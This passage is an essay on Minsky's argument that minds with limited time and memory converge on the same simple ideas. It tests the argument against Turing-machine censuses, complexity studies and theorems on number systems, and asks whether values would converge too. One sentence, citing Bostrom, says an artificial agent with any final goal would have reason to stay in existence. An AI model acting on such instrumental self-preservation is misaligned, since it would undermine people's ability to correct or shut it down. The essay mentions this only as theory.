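# Would minds with limited time and memory arrive at the same simple ideas, and the same values?

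## Minsky's argument that limited minds think alike

Marvin Minsky was an American computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that humans could converse with intelligent aliens, despite having different bodies and no shared ancestry or history, because both would think in similar ways. He reasoned that both would have limited time, memory and materials, and that these limits would push them towards the same simple ideas.

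Minsky defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships. Speed matters to him. He estimates that flight took a trillion bird-years to evolve, whereas people worked out how to fly in a tiny fraction of that time. A coral reef, however large, therefore does not count as the work of an intelligence. Little else in the argument applies only to aliens, and Minsky applies parts of it to computers and to two people talking.

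Minsky's argument is about ideas. He wrote very little about the separate question of whether it extends to values.

### The steps of the argument

Minsky does not number his premises. In order, they run roughly as follows:

1. Every problem-solver works within limits on space, time and materials.
2. A mind develops by searching through possible processes and keeping those that work.
3. Such a search reaches relatively simple processes before complicated ones, because a search in any other order would be hopelessly inefficient.
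4. Certain simple ideas have no close and equally simple rival. Anything that resembles one of them is either the same idea or vastly more complicated.
5. Therefore minds with different origins will come upon the same ideas, and can use them to communicate.

Few would dispute that problem-solvers face limits. The claim that searches reach simple processes first is less certain, since evolution works by accident. Minsky accepts this for the fine details but holds that on larger scales evolution still tends to try simple ways first. He adds that humans, as the first species on Earth to develop a large intelligence, probably did so in some likely way, but this is an inference from a single case. The argument depends most on the claim that some ideas have no close rival, and judging that claim requires a clearer notion of a simple process.

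### Turing machines and program length

Minsky's processes are Turing machines, the minimal computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines such a machine as having a tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines everything the machine does. Each rule applies to one combination of state and symbol, and makes the machine either write a symbol or move one cell left or right, then enter a specified state. If no rule applies, the machine halts.

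A Turing machine can add one to a number with four rules. Suppose the tape represents the number as an unbroken row of 1s, and the head starts on the leftmost 1. The machine moves right as long as it reads 1s. At the first 0, it writes a 1, which lengthens the row, and changes state. It then moves left until it reads a 0, steps back onto the row and halts.

The standard definition allows an endless tape and unlimited time because it is meant to settle what a machine could compute in principle. Minsky is interested in what a search with little tape or time would find early on. He and his student Daniel Bobrow looked through the first few thousand such machines, and every one that did anything interesting repeatedly added one symbol to a row.

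For Turing machines one can gauge simplicity by counting rules. A more general measure is program length, the number of bits it takes to write a program in a given language. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines the complexity of a string of symbols x as

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a universal computer (one that can run any program), p is a program and l(p) is its length in bits. In words, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The usual name for it is Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. A string of a million 1s has a very low K, since a few words describe it. A random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The choice of language matters too: as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out, an object's complexity is trivially small if the language already has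 a built-in command for it.

### The sparseness principle

Minsky's sparseness principle holds that if two fairly simple processes produce similar results, those results will usually be exactly the same. He offers it to explain why "two plus two equals four" seems to need no evidence, and why people whose minds differ in other ways agree perfectly about numbers. If the principle holds for any search through possible processes, aliens should agree with us about numbers too.

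Minsky's reason is that a small set of rules can generate a vast world of consequences, but there are too few small sets for most vast worlds to have one. For example, fewer than 2¹¹, or 2,048, binary programs have ten bits or fewer, while there are 2¹⁰⁰ different strings of 100 bits, so almost none of those strings has a program that short. Minsky infers that one cannot change the consequences slightly and expect an equally small change in the rules behind them.

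This does not quite follow. Changing one digit in the string of a million 1s to a 0 gives a new string that also has a short description: a million 1s, except at a given place. Naming the place takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The two strings are similar but not identical, and neither is vastly complicated. Counting programs shows that short ones are rare, but it doesn't show that different simple things are never similar. For arithmetic, Minsky has to rely on the further claim that the parts of the number system depend on each other so closely that his own attempts to alter one number upset all the others.

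Another difficulty is that Minsky's argument doesn't rule out simple alternatives that are very different from his special ideas. He describes these ideas as having no easily accessible alternatives, by which he means very different ideas that could serve the same purposes. But the reason he gives is that nothing *resembling* them is comparably simple. A trader, for example, can check a delivery of grain by counting the sacks or by balancing the load against a reference stone. Balancing does not resemble counting, but it may work just as well for this purpose. Minsky's search with Bobrow gives his claim some support, because it found no other interesting behaviour, though it covered only very small machines.

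### The economics principle

The sparseness principle is meant to show that minds which need a certain kind of idea will arrive at the same one. Minsky's economics principle is a separate argument that minds need certain kinds of idea in the first place. He holds that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and ways to formulate and remember procedures for achieving those goals. He reasons that a mind's power depends on how well it manages its resources. It needs the idea of an object to manage space and the materials that fill it, and the idea of a goal to manage its time, including the time it spends thinking.

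If this is right, any alien worth talking to will have some symbols for objects, but it could still divide the world into objects quite different from ours. Minsky uses sparseness to argue against this, and says that it makes the thesis more precise. Yet the only example he works through is arithmetic. He says only that he suspects objects, causes and goals have the same character. His case for them therefore rests largely on separate arguments that a mind needs each one.

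### Why minds need objects

Suppose a scene has 50 features, each of which may or may not matter. Those features have 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A mind that remembered every subset as a separate case would effectively never meet the same case twice, so what it learned from one case would not help with the next. Learning becomes possible when a mind groups features so that some of the subsets become predictable. Minsky calls such a grouping an object.

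Minsky imagines a critic who objects that aliens might perceive whole scenes at once, as a steady flow, without our clumsy division into things. He answers that this would take too many resources. A brain needs nourishment and makes an animal clumsier, so the animal gains a great deal by using the same machinery on one part of a problem after another. He compares holistic perception to a hologram, which makes it easy to tell whether one picture contains a copy of another, but hard to tell whether a picture contains two parts that stand in a given relation. Two holograms of whole scenes would not match at all unless the scenes were virtually the same.

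Minsky thinks human grammar reflects the same economy. A clause can sit inside another clause, which lets a speaker treat a complicated description as a single item and build on it. He thinks a mind that could not do this with its own thoughts would lack general intelligence, whatever its other skills.

The arithmetic of subsets is hard to dispute, but it supports only the need for some grouping, and Minsky's definition of an object covers nearly any grouping that helps with prediction. A creature that tracked currents or temperature gradients, and had no notion of a solid body, would still have objects in his sense. The claim is fairly safe on this reading, but we can infer little from it about whether the creature would have the same objects we do.

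### Why minds need causes and goals

Predictable features are useful only if a mind can connect them with actions, and Minsky defines causes by that connection. For him, "Y happened because of X" means that X stands out among the features that help predict which actions can lead to Y. Knowing a cause thus lets an animal predict better than chance, and finding better causes gives it more control over its surroundings. With enough causes, it can string imagined actions together and make plans.

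Such predictions become infeasible when a change results from many small effects, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Minsky thinks the only way forward is to describe the situation in terms of parts, so that the effects of an action stay mostly within one part. He finds traces of this habit in language. People say "it soon will start to rain" and supply an actor where there is none. He even suggests that the belief in a self has the same origin, since a mind that must find a cause for everything will want one for its own actions, and calls it "I". These remarks about language are guesses, as he acknowledges. The point about localised effects is stronger, but it depends on the world as well as on the mind, because dividing a problem into parts helps only where the effects of actions do stay local.

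Minsky draws on the General Problem Solver in his account of goals. The artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). In their theory, a system can make progress when it is not obvious what to do by looking for actions that replace a problem with easier problems. Someone who wants to cross an ocean, for example, may first need a ticket, and before that some money, which they already know how to earn. Each intermediate aim is a subgoal.

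Minsky admits he cannot prove that every intelligence must work this way. He argues that the method is simple and powerful, and that he knows of no other idea of comparable power. This is reasonable given the options known in 1985, but it is weaker than the argument about objects, which is at least supported by a calculation.

### The limits Minsky sets

Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and says that, for brevity, he will pretend things are clearer than they are. He assumes throughout that the aliens want to cooperate. He also doubts that the argument applies to minds far more advanced than ours. He says it may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still concern themselves with survival, communication and control of the physical world.

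Minsky admits that he cannot state the reason for sparseness with full precision, because whether two ideas are similar depends on what one wants to use them for. He expects the principle to fail at some point for complicated things, which can vary in all kinds of ways. He also does not trust introspection to tell us which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy, but it takes very complex machinery in the brain, and some aliens might find it astonishing.

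Minsky thinks the shared ideas extend beyond arithmetic. He suspects that sparseness would support the scheme in *Lincos*, a book by the mathematician Hans Freudenthal, which starts from elementary mathematics and builds up to messages about social life. Minsky's own candidates include linear approximation, simple program-like processes and utility, a measure of how much an agent wants an outcome. He says humans and aliens could use these ideas to discuss arrangements for trade.

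### From shared ideas to shared values

Minds that share the concepts of utility and trade need not share values. Two minds can have the same concept of utility but value quite different things most, and trade often works because the parties want different things. Minsky comes closest to a common motive when he lists self-awareness among the things any fast problem-solver needs, saying that it provides for the problem-solver's own welfare. But he includes it because it helps with solving problems, and he never names an end that all intelligent beings would pursue for its own sake. When his critic asks about aliens who have evolved far beyond us, he replies that we may be "unable to sympathize with what they come to regard as important", although we might still recognise how they keep account of space and time.

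In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this difference as one between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal, as a traveller wants a ticket. Minsky's subgoals are all instrumental in this sense. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals for an artificial mind include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi without end. An agent with either goal would have reason to stay in existence so that it could go on counting or calculating, even if it didn't value survival for its own sake.

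Minsky's premises are compatible with two hypotheses about values. The first is that resource limits lead minds to particular final goals, much as they are supposed to lead minds to arithmetic. A few of the things a mind could want for their own sake would be so much simpler than the rest that separate searches would settle on them. The second is that resource limits determine which tools are useful but don't determine final goals, so minds of different origin would all count, plan, look for causes and bargain, each for its own ends.

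Natural selection could give two species the same motives whether or not those motives were simple. Bostrom remarks that an evolved alien might well care about food, injury and protecting its offspring, as animals on Earth do, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them. To support the first hypothesis, that resource limits select final goals, minds would have to share goals that their histories did not already favour.

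## Exhaustive searches through small programs

Both hypotheses assume that limited minds at least arrive at the same ideas. Minsky's only experimental evidence for this is his search with Bobrow.

A search through sets of rules, one by one, did not get far because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of rules. Of the first few thousand machines these rules defined, some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that remained kept adding a symbol to a row.

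Minsky calls these few programs A-machines and treats them as the starting point of arithmetic. A B-machine would count in a similar but not identical way. He draws the space of programs as a spreading triangle, with an X for each useless process, A-machines scattered throughout and a single B near the bottom. The drawing is only a sketch, and he never describes an actual B-machine. He infers that even the simplest B-machine must be so complicated that a brain would find many A-machines first.

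### An A-machine at work

Minsky doesn't print a rule table, but one is easy to write. In the version below, each rule writes a symbol and then moves the head, whereas the rules described earlier did one or the other.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | right | A |
| A | 0 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 0 | right | A |

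Suppose the tape holds a single 1 and the machine starts on that 1 in state A. Four cells of the tape are enough to follow the first round.

| Step | Tape | Head on cell | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0100 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 0100 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 0110 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 0110 | 1 | B |
| 4 | 0110 | 2 | A |

After four steps the machine is back in state A on the leftmost 1, and the row is one symbol longer. The next round takes six steps and leaves 111. A round that starts with n 1s takes 2n + 2 steps: n to cross the row, one to add a symbol, n to come back and one to turn round.

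A single rule can lengthen a string in much the same way. If a machine in state A reads 0, writes 1, moves right and stays in state A, it will add a 1 to a blank tape at every step, though it never goes back over what it has written. It is therefore unsurprising that a search through small machines finds many that lengthen strings.

### Gaps in the account

Minsky presents the search as an anecdote and gives it one paragraph. He doesn't report how many machines fell into each group, how many states and symbols they had, what inputs he gave them or how long he ran them. He doesn't define "interesting", so a reader can't tell whether he and Bobrow dismissed some machines as dull even though they did something other than counting. He also doesn't give a test for whether two behaviours are similar.

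The search was also very small. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) uses a format that allows 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols. If Minsky used a similar format, searching a few thousand machines would not have taken him much beyond two states. Such machines can do little except halt, loop or add symbols, so finding no B-machines among them is weak evidence about slightly larger machines.

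### The census of five-state machines

People have since surveyed much larger machines, for a different reason. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó posed the busy beaver game, which is to find the n-state machine that runs longest on a blank tape before halting. To solve it for a given n, people have to determine whether each machine of that size ever halts. No general method can do this for every machine, so they have to devise methods that work on large families of machines.

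Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that, among five-state, two-symbol Turing machines that halt when started on a blank tape, the longest run is 47,176,870 steps. They collaborated through bbchallenge, an open online project whose members mostly have no academic post, and checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs.

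There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state rule table, but many differ only in the names of the states or in rules the machine never uses. The team avoided this repetition by starting with an empty table and adding a rule only when a running machine needed one. This left 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 run forever. The table shows how many machines each method decided.

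| Method | Machines decided |
|---|---|
| Running the machine briefly and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Tracking only short stretches of tape around the head | 6,005,142 |
| Treating repeated blocks of symbols as repeatable without limit | 6,577 |
| Finding a finite automaton, a simple pattern-recogniser, that rules out halting | 23 |
| Finding an automaton that also keeps a running total | 17 |
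| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Proving the case individually | 13 |
| Reducing the machine to one already decided | 24 |
| Total | 181,385,789 |

The first method identifies nearly all the machines that halt, as well as 126,994,099 that loop. The second records the few symbols on either side of the head and works out every combination that could follow. If none of them leads to a halt, the machine must run forever. This fairly simple method identified 99.89% of the non-halting machines that the first had missed.

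### Which machines resemble A-machines

Loops correspond to a kind of behaviour, unlike most of these methods. A cycler returns to the same tape, head position and state, so it repeats itself for ever. A translated cycler repeats the same steps further along the tape. Blanchard and colleagues found that about 14% of the loops (roughly 18 million machines) were cyclers and 86% (roughly 109 million) were translated cyclers.

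They also describe several looser families:

- Bouncers sweep back and forth across a pattern that grows steadily.
- Exponential counters run through the numbers in a notation such as binary, and take exponentially longer to reach each new digit.
- Bells produce a series of bell shapes when one plots the tape over time. The longest-running five-state machine belongs to this family.

Other machines draw fractals or double helices. The team warns against taking the families too seriously, because many machines are hybrids and very different processes can produce similar pictures. It doesn't say how many machines are bouncers, counters or bells.

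Bouncers are the closest to A-machines. The four-rule machine above is a bouncer because it sweeps across its row and adds one symbol on each trip. The one-rule machine also fits Minsky's description, but it is a translated cycler. Translated cyclers also include machines that drift along a blank tape and write nothing, so the 109 million is not a count of A-machines.

The census broadly agrees with what Minsky saw. About 27% of the machines halt, 10% repeat the same cycle forever, and most of the rest repeat one simple action as they move along. Larger machines do not quickly become more varied. The share of endless machines that the loop test missed rose only from 3.4% with four states to 4.5% with five.

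These shares differ from the odds that a random search would find each behaviour, because the census leaves out machines with a rule for every situation, which obviously never halt, and treats many equivalent tables as one machine. It also starts every machine on a blank tape, whereas Minsky's machines had input, so it can't show whether a machine would erase its input or do something useful with a number. Even so, bbchallenge has published its full list of machines, so anyone could now repeat Minsky's search with a stated definition of "interesting".

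### Counters in other notations

Of the thirteen machines that needed individual proofs, five hold three numbers on the tape as rows of symbols and keep a fixed relation between the numbers. Another five run two binary counters side by side. Another machine, nicknamed Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a translated cycle. Nobody could have discovered the cycle by running the machine one step at a time, so watching machines for a while is not a reliable way to classify them.

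Skelet #10 runs two counters in base Fibonacci. Each place in this notation stands for a Fibonacci number (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the previous two), and neighbouring places never both hold a 1. Seventeen is 13 + 3 + 1, so it is written 100101. The numbers from one to five are 1, 10, 100, 101 and 1000, whereas in binary they are 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101. Other five-state machines count in base 2, base 3 or base 3/2.

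Skelet #17, the last machine the team settled, is less closely related to counting, and the team does not class it as a counter. It keeps a list of whole numbers on its tape and transforms them by rules related to Gray code, an ordering of binary strings in which each string differs from the next in only one place, as in 00, 01, 11, 10.

Whether a Fibonacci counter is a B-machine depends on when two ways of counting are considered the same. If they must leave the same marks on the tape, it is a B-machine, because it produces an endless series of strings, as an A-machine does, but different ones. It would not be vastly more complicated than an A-machine, since a five-state table has at most ten rules and the counter above has four rules. Minsky would still be right that it comes much later, because a search in order of size has to go through about seven billion four-state tables before it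 reaches any with five states.

A more sensible test is whether one can translate between the two. Every whole number has exactly one Fibonacci numeral, and the counter always moves to the numeral for the next number, so someone who knew the notation could turn its output into rows of 1s without losing information. By this test, the machines count the same numbers in different notations, like Roman and Arabic numerals, and the sparseness principle still holds.

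It may be too easy to translate a machine's behavior into counting. Any machine that never repeats itself passes through a first configuration, a second, a third and so on, and one could call that counting. Minsky comes close to accepting this when he writes that the A-machine is part of every process that can generate an endless chain of different things. But then his finding that interesting machines all count would follow partly from what he means by counting, and would be weaker evidence about which ideas a search is likely to reach.

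Cyclers are better candidates for B-machines. Once a cycler has settled into a loop of six steps, its configurations repeat like the hours on a six-hour clock. This resembles counting but cannot be translated into ordinary counting, because the whole numbers never return to zero. People use this kind of arithmetic for hours and days of the week, but Minsky calls it useless for keeping track of real things. He points out that if 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would have to be zero. His search classed cyclers with the machines "trapped in circles", so its result rests partly on a judgement about what counting is for.

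### Six states and unsolved problems

With a sixth state, some machines become too hard for anyone to classify. Blanchard and colleagues call these machines Cryptids and have found about a dozen of them. Classifying several of them depends on questions like the Collatz problem. In that problem, you start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Nobody has been able to prove that this always leads to 1.

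The best-known six-state Cryptid is Antihydra. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It also keeps a tally that starts at zero, adding two for each even number and subtracting one for each odd number. It halts only if it reaches an odd number when the tally is zero. After the first eight numbers, the tally is 10.

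If even and odd numbers continue to appear about equally often, the tally will keep growing. Under a probabilistic model, the chance that Antihydra ever halts is below 1 in 10^200,000,000. This is not a proof, and the team expects one to be very hard to find.

Cryptids are a problem for anyone who extends Minsky's result to larger programs. His machines either did nothing of interest or counted, but a search that reached six states would find much else. Numbers still turn up, since the short description of Antihydra consists of multiplying, rounding and keeping a tally. But people wrote that description, and they would naturally look for arithmetic, so it doesn't show that a different mind would describe the machine the same way.

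### How often each string appears

Instead of classifying behaviour, one can count outputs. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, surveyed five-state machines on a blank tape and recorded what each one left behind when it halted. They then calculated, for every string s,

D(s) = (number of machines that halt with output s) / (number of machines that halt).

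Their format allows about 26.6 trillion machines. They used symmetries, such as the one between left and right, to avoid running them all, but the job still took 18 days on 25 processors. They were interested in D(s) because of a theorem that strings with a high probability of appearing as output also have short programs.

The machines produced 99,608 different strings. The most frequent were 1 and 0, then the four strings of two symbols, then 111 and 000. Of the 128 strings with seven symbols, the most common were 1111111 and 0000000. Strings with one different symbol at the end, such as 1111110, came next, followed by the alternating strings 1010101 and 0101010. The rarest were irregular strings such as 1110100.

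The ranking changes little with the size of the machine. Four-state machines produce 1,832 of the same strings, and the two rankings of those strings have a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The smaller machines make up a negligible part of the larger set, so this overlap does not explain the correlation.

Soler-Toscano and colleagues stopped every machine after 500 steps. They fitted a curve to the halting times and estimated that the chance of a halting machine running longer was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷³. This was far too low. Their own sample of 12.3 billion machines included 50 that halted between 500 and 5,000 steps, and the later census found 183 that were still running after 4,100 steps but eventually halted. These machines are too few to change the ranking of common strings much, but they include those with the largest outputs. The longest string in the 2012 results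 has 49 symbols, while the longest-running machine visits 12,289 cells.

The results support part of Minsky's picture, since among strings of a given length, small programs most often output a row of identical symbols. They do not show how common A-machines are, because an A-machine never halts and so never contributes a string.

### Other kinds of program

An alien brain is unlikely to be a Turing machine, so it matters whether other kinds of program produce the same strings most often. One alternative is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own symbol and those of its neighbours. Another is a tag system, which repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end.

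*On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009), by Hector Zenil and Jean-Paul Delahaye, describes how to compare the outputs of small programs by cutting each output into short overlapping pieces and counting the pieces. For example, if four machines produce 01010, 11111, 11111 and 01, the three-symbol pieces are 111 six times, 010 twice and 101 once, so their frequencies are 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. For tag systems, Zenil and Delahaye randomly sampled 2,000 of the 50,625 systems of one type.

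Other papers compare Turing machines with cellular automata. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* compares them on strings of three symbols after 30 steps. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) uses strings of four symbols and finds that the frequencies from the two kinds of program converge. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) is more cautious about such comparisons in general. It describes the rankings as correlated "at various degrees of confidence" and treats their robustness as an open question.

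Strings this short are an easy test. Reversing a string or swapping its 0s and 1s does not change its complexity, so the eight strings of three symbols fall into just three groups: 000 and 111, 010 and 101, and the other four. Three groups can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. Strings of four symbols form six groups with 720 possible orders, so agreement there is better evidence. But it is still evidence about short strings of 0s and 1s, which are very different from ideas such as cause or goal.

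### Wolfram's opposing view

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist who has spent decades surveying simple programs, thinks different minds could pick out very different things from the space of possible computations. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he starts from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which almost any program whose behaviour is not obviously simple can be as sophisticated as any other. He infers that the weather's computations are as sophisticated as a human brain's, and calls the weather an alien intelligence.

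Wolfram imagines a single object, the ruliad, that contains all possible computations. Each observer samples only part of it. An alien intelligence might sample it so differently that it experienced other laws of physics. For instance, it might never group the smallest elements of the world into continuous space. He thinks human technology, too, is selected from what exists to suit human purposes. If he is right, the ideas that people find natural may reflect which part of the ruliad they happen to sample.

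Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a mind. When his critic asks whether storms and streams might be intelligent in other ways, Minsky replies that it makes no sense to call them intelligent unless one can say how their intelligence is similar to ours. His argument concerns things that solve hard problems quickly with limited resources, so a storm that samples the ruliad differently is not a counterexample.

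Wolfram claims that the core laws of known physics follow from two facts about observers like us: we take ourselves to persist through time, and we have limited computing power. If he is right, other observers with both traits should find the same laws, which is close to Minsky's conclusion. But the deduction is Wolfram's own and depends on his theory of physics, so it adds little independent support.

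The census doesn't settle the matter. Most five-state machines do very simple things, and quite simple methods were enough to determine whether nearly all the others halt. But a machine that does little on a blank tape may do far more when given an input, which Wolfram's principle allows.

### What a mind would find useful

A complete enumeration can show which behaviours are common among short programs of a given kind, but not which of them a mind would keep. The most common behaviours in these searches are halting, looping and drifting along the tape, and Minsky classes such processes as useless. He needs some standard of usefulness to pick out the A-machines, and it comes from the tasks a mind faces.

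Usefulness and simplicity can also conflict. To record the number 1,000, an A-machine needs a thousand 1s, while a binary counter needs ten digits and a Fibonacci counter fifteen. A mind with little time to search would find the A-machine first, but a mind with little memory would have good reason to replace it with something more complicated. Limits on time and memory therefore favour different programs here, though the programs represent the same numbers.

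## Proofs about arithmetic and its close alternatives

A search can only cover programs up to some size, but a proof can cover alternatives of every size. Several theorems in algebra and logic are relevant to Minsky's boldest claim about arithmetic, that anything resembling it is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary". He supports the claim by trying to alter the number system in three ways: skipping the number 4, making 139 equal 145, and adding a third sign to plus and minus.

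### Skipping the number 4

If counting skips 4 and runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on, then 2 + 2 has to be 5. Minsky asks what 5 + 5 would then be and offers 8 and 10 as candidates, but the answer is 9. Each numeral from 5 up now stands for the number one below it, so the old 4 + 4 = 8 becomes 5 + 5 = 9.

Let f(n) = n for numbers up to 3 and f(n) = n + 1 from 4 onwards. The new sum of f(a) and f(b) is f(a + b), and their new product is f(ab). Every true equation about the old numbers then translates into a true equation about the new ones. Mathematicians call such a translation an isomorphism, and treat isomorphic systems as the same structure under different names. Minsky correctly reaches the same conclusion here.

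One can leave a real gap at 4, but only by removing 1 and 2 as well, since 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 both make 4. The remaining numbers are 0, 3, 5, 6, 7 and every whole number after that, which are the amounts one can pay with coins worth 3, 5 and 7. Adding or multiplying these numbers never produces 4, but nobody could use them to count sheep one at a time.

### Making 139 equal 145

Minsky's deduction that 6 must be zero depends on subtracting 139 from both sides of 139 = 145. The deduction fails for a mind that only adds and multiplies. Adding 1 to both sides gives 140 = 146, and repeating this makes every number from 139 onwards equal to the number six places later. The numbers from 0 to 138 are unaffected, so 4 + 5 is still 9.

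The resulting system has 145 numbers. To calculate in it, you work out the ordinary answer and, if that is above 144, subtract 6 repeatedly until it is 144 or less. Thus 100 + 30 is 130, 100 + 50 is 144, and 142 + 143 is 141. The rule never gives conflicting answers, because adding 6 to a number in the loop changes a sum by 6 and a product by a multiple of 6, so the answer lands on the same point of the loop. However, you can no longer always subtract the same number from both sides of an equation, because 139 + 6 equals 139 + 0 although 6 is not 0.

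Minsky's complaint that such systems can't keep track of real things is fair for a six-hour clock, but a shepherd with a hundred sheep would never notice the difference between this system and ordinary arithmetic. The system also needs little memory, since eight bits are enough to store any of its numbers. Any counter with a fixed amount of memory has a limited number of states, so if it keeps counting, it eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats from there. Engineers often accept this in computers, where an eight-bit counter typically goes from 255 back to 0.

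The thesis is therefore false as Minsky words it. He could reply that 139 and 6 are arbitrary choices that other minds would have no reason to make, but this helps him only in part. Two creatures whose counters loop at different points would still agree about every calculation that stays below both loops, so they could talk about small numbers, though they would not share all of arithmetic.

### A third sign

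As a schoolboy, Minsky heard that minus times minus is plus and spent days looking for numbers with three signs. He gave up, and concludes in his essay that no such system exists. One does exist. Call the new signs s and t, and let multiplication go round a cycle, so that s × s = t, s × t = 1 and t × t = s. A number consists of some amount of each sign. In ordinary arithmetic equal amounts of plus and minus cancel, and here equal amounts of all three signs cancel:

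1 + s + t = 0.

For example, (1 + s) × (1 + s) = 1 + 2s + t, and taking away one of each sign leaves s.

One can picture the system as three arrows of equal length, pointing out from one spot a third of a turn apart. Following each arrow once, end to end, leads back to the start, and one can reach any point on the plane by stretching and combining the arrows. Multiplying by s turns the plane through a third of a turn. This system is the complex numbers, which people usually build from the ordinary numbers and a quantity i whose square is −1. In terms of i, s = (−1 + i√3)/2.

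Minsky mentions the complex numbers and says they have four signs, presumably 1, i, −1 and −i. The same numbers have three signs or four depending on which directions one starts from. He was wrong that nobody could find a three-signed arithmetic, but the counterexample fits his theory well, because a search from an unusual starting point led to a structure that mathematicians already knew.

The German mathematician Georg Frobenius proved in the 1870s that only three number systems meet a certain set of conditions. The system must contain the real numbers and need only finitely many real numbers to specify each of its members. It must allow division by anything but zero and obey the usual rules of addition and multiplication, though it may break the rule that ab = ba. The three systems are the real numbers, the complex numbers and the quaternions, whose members take one, two and four real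 numbers to specify, respectively. In the quaternions, ab and ba can differ.

No system needs exactly three amounts, as a short calculation shows. Any such system would contain an i with i² = −1, and a further element j independent of 1 and i. The product ij would then equal a + bi + cj for some real a, b and c. Multiplying both sides by i on the left gives −j = ai − b + c(ij). Substituting a + bi + cj for ij makes the amount of j on the right c², while the amount on the left is −1. So c² = −1, which no real number satisfies.

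Frobenius's list is short because he requires division to be possible. If equal amounts of the three signs do not cancel, they form another consistent system, in which every number keeps three separate amounts. In this system, it is impossible to divide by 1 + s + t, because multiplying it by 1, s or t gives the same result. But the system's rules are no harder to state, so a mind that never needed to divide would have no reason to avoid it.

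### Dedekind's axioms

For the whole numbers themselves, the German mathematician Richard Dedekind proved a uniqueness result in 1888. With 0 as the first number, his conditions are these:

- Every number has exactly one successor.
- 0 is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- Any set that contains 0, and contains the successor of each of its members, contains every number. This is the principle of induction.

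Any two systems that meet these conditions are isomorphic. The isomorphism pairs the 0 of one system with the 0 of the other, then the successor of each 0, and so on. Induction ensures that the pairing includes every number, and the other conditions ensure that it matches each number with only one other.

Minsky's number system without a 4 meets all of the conditions, but his two looping systems each break one. On a six-hour clock, 0 is the successor of 5, but the conditions don't allow 0 to be a successor. When 139 equals 145, 138 and 144 have the same successor, but different numbers must have different successors. Both looping systems satisfy induction, because counting up from 0 reaches everything in them.

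Philosophers disagree about whether results like Dedekind's theorem are enough to explain how people manage to refer to one structure, and Button and Walsh (2015) survey the debate. One worry is that Dedekind's induction principle covers every set of numbers. There are more such sets than there are sentences in any language, so a finite reasoner can't describe them all and can apply induction only to properties it can express.

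Peano arithmetic (PA) builds in this restriction. Its axioms describe successor, addition and multiplication, and it has a separate induction axiom for each property expressible with these notions and the usual logical words. It is a first-order theory, meaning that "every" and "some" range over numbers, not sets of numbers.

This weaker form of induction no longer fixes one structure. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2023) gives the standard argument. It adds a new name c to the language, along with the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on without end. Any finite selection of these axioms is true of the ordinary numbers, because c can stand for a number that the selection doesn't mention. By the compactness theorem, a basic result of logic, if every finite selection of axioms has a model (a structure in which they are all true), so does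 the whole list. In that model, c is larger than every ordinary number.

Models of this kind are called nonstandard. They contain c + 1, c − 1, 2c and the sum of all the numbers up to c. They obey every axiom of PA, so they resemble arithmetic very closely without being identical to it, and a simple one would refute Minsky's claim.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

In 1959 the American logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved that there are no simple ones. A model is computable if one can label its elements with ordinary whole numbers so that a Turing machine can calculate its operations from the labels. Tennenbaum's theorem is that no nonstandard model of PA has computable addition, and none has computable multiplication. Smith (2011), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*, gives a proof for addition that runs roughly as follows:

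1. Number all programs. Put a program on list A if it outputs 0 when it receives its own number, and on list B if it outputs 1. No program can divide the whole numbers into two groups with all of A in one and all of B in the other. Suppose program x did so, by outputting 1 for A's group and 0 for B's. If x outputs 1 for its own number, it places itself with A although it belongs to B. If it outputs 0, it places itself with B although it belongs to A.
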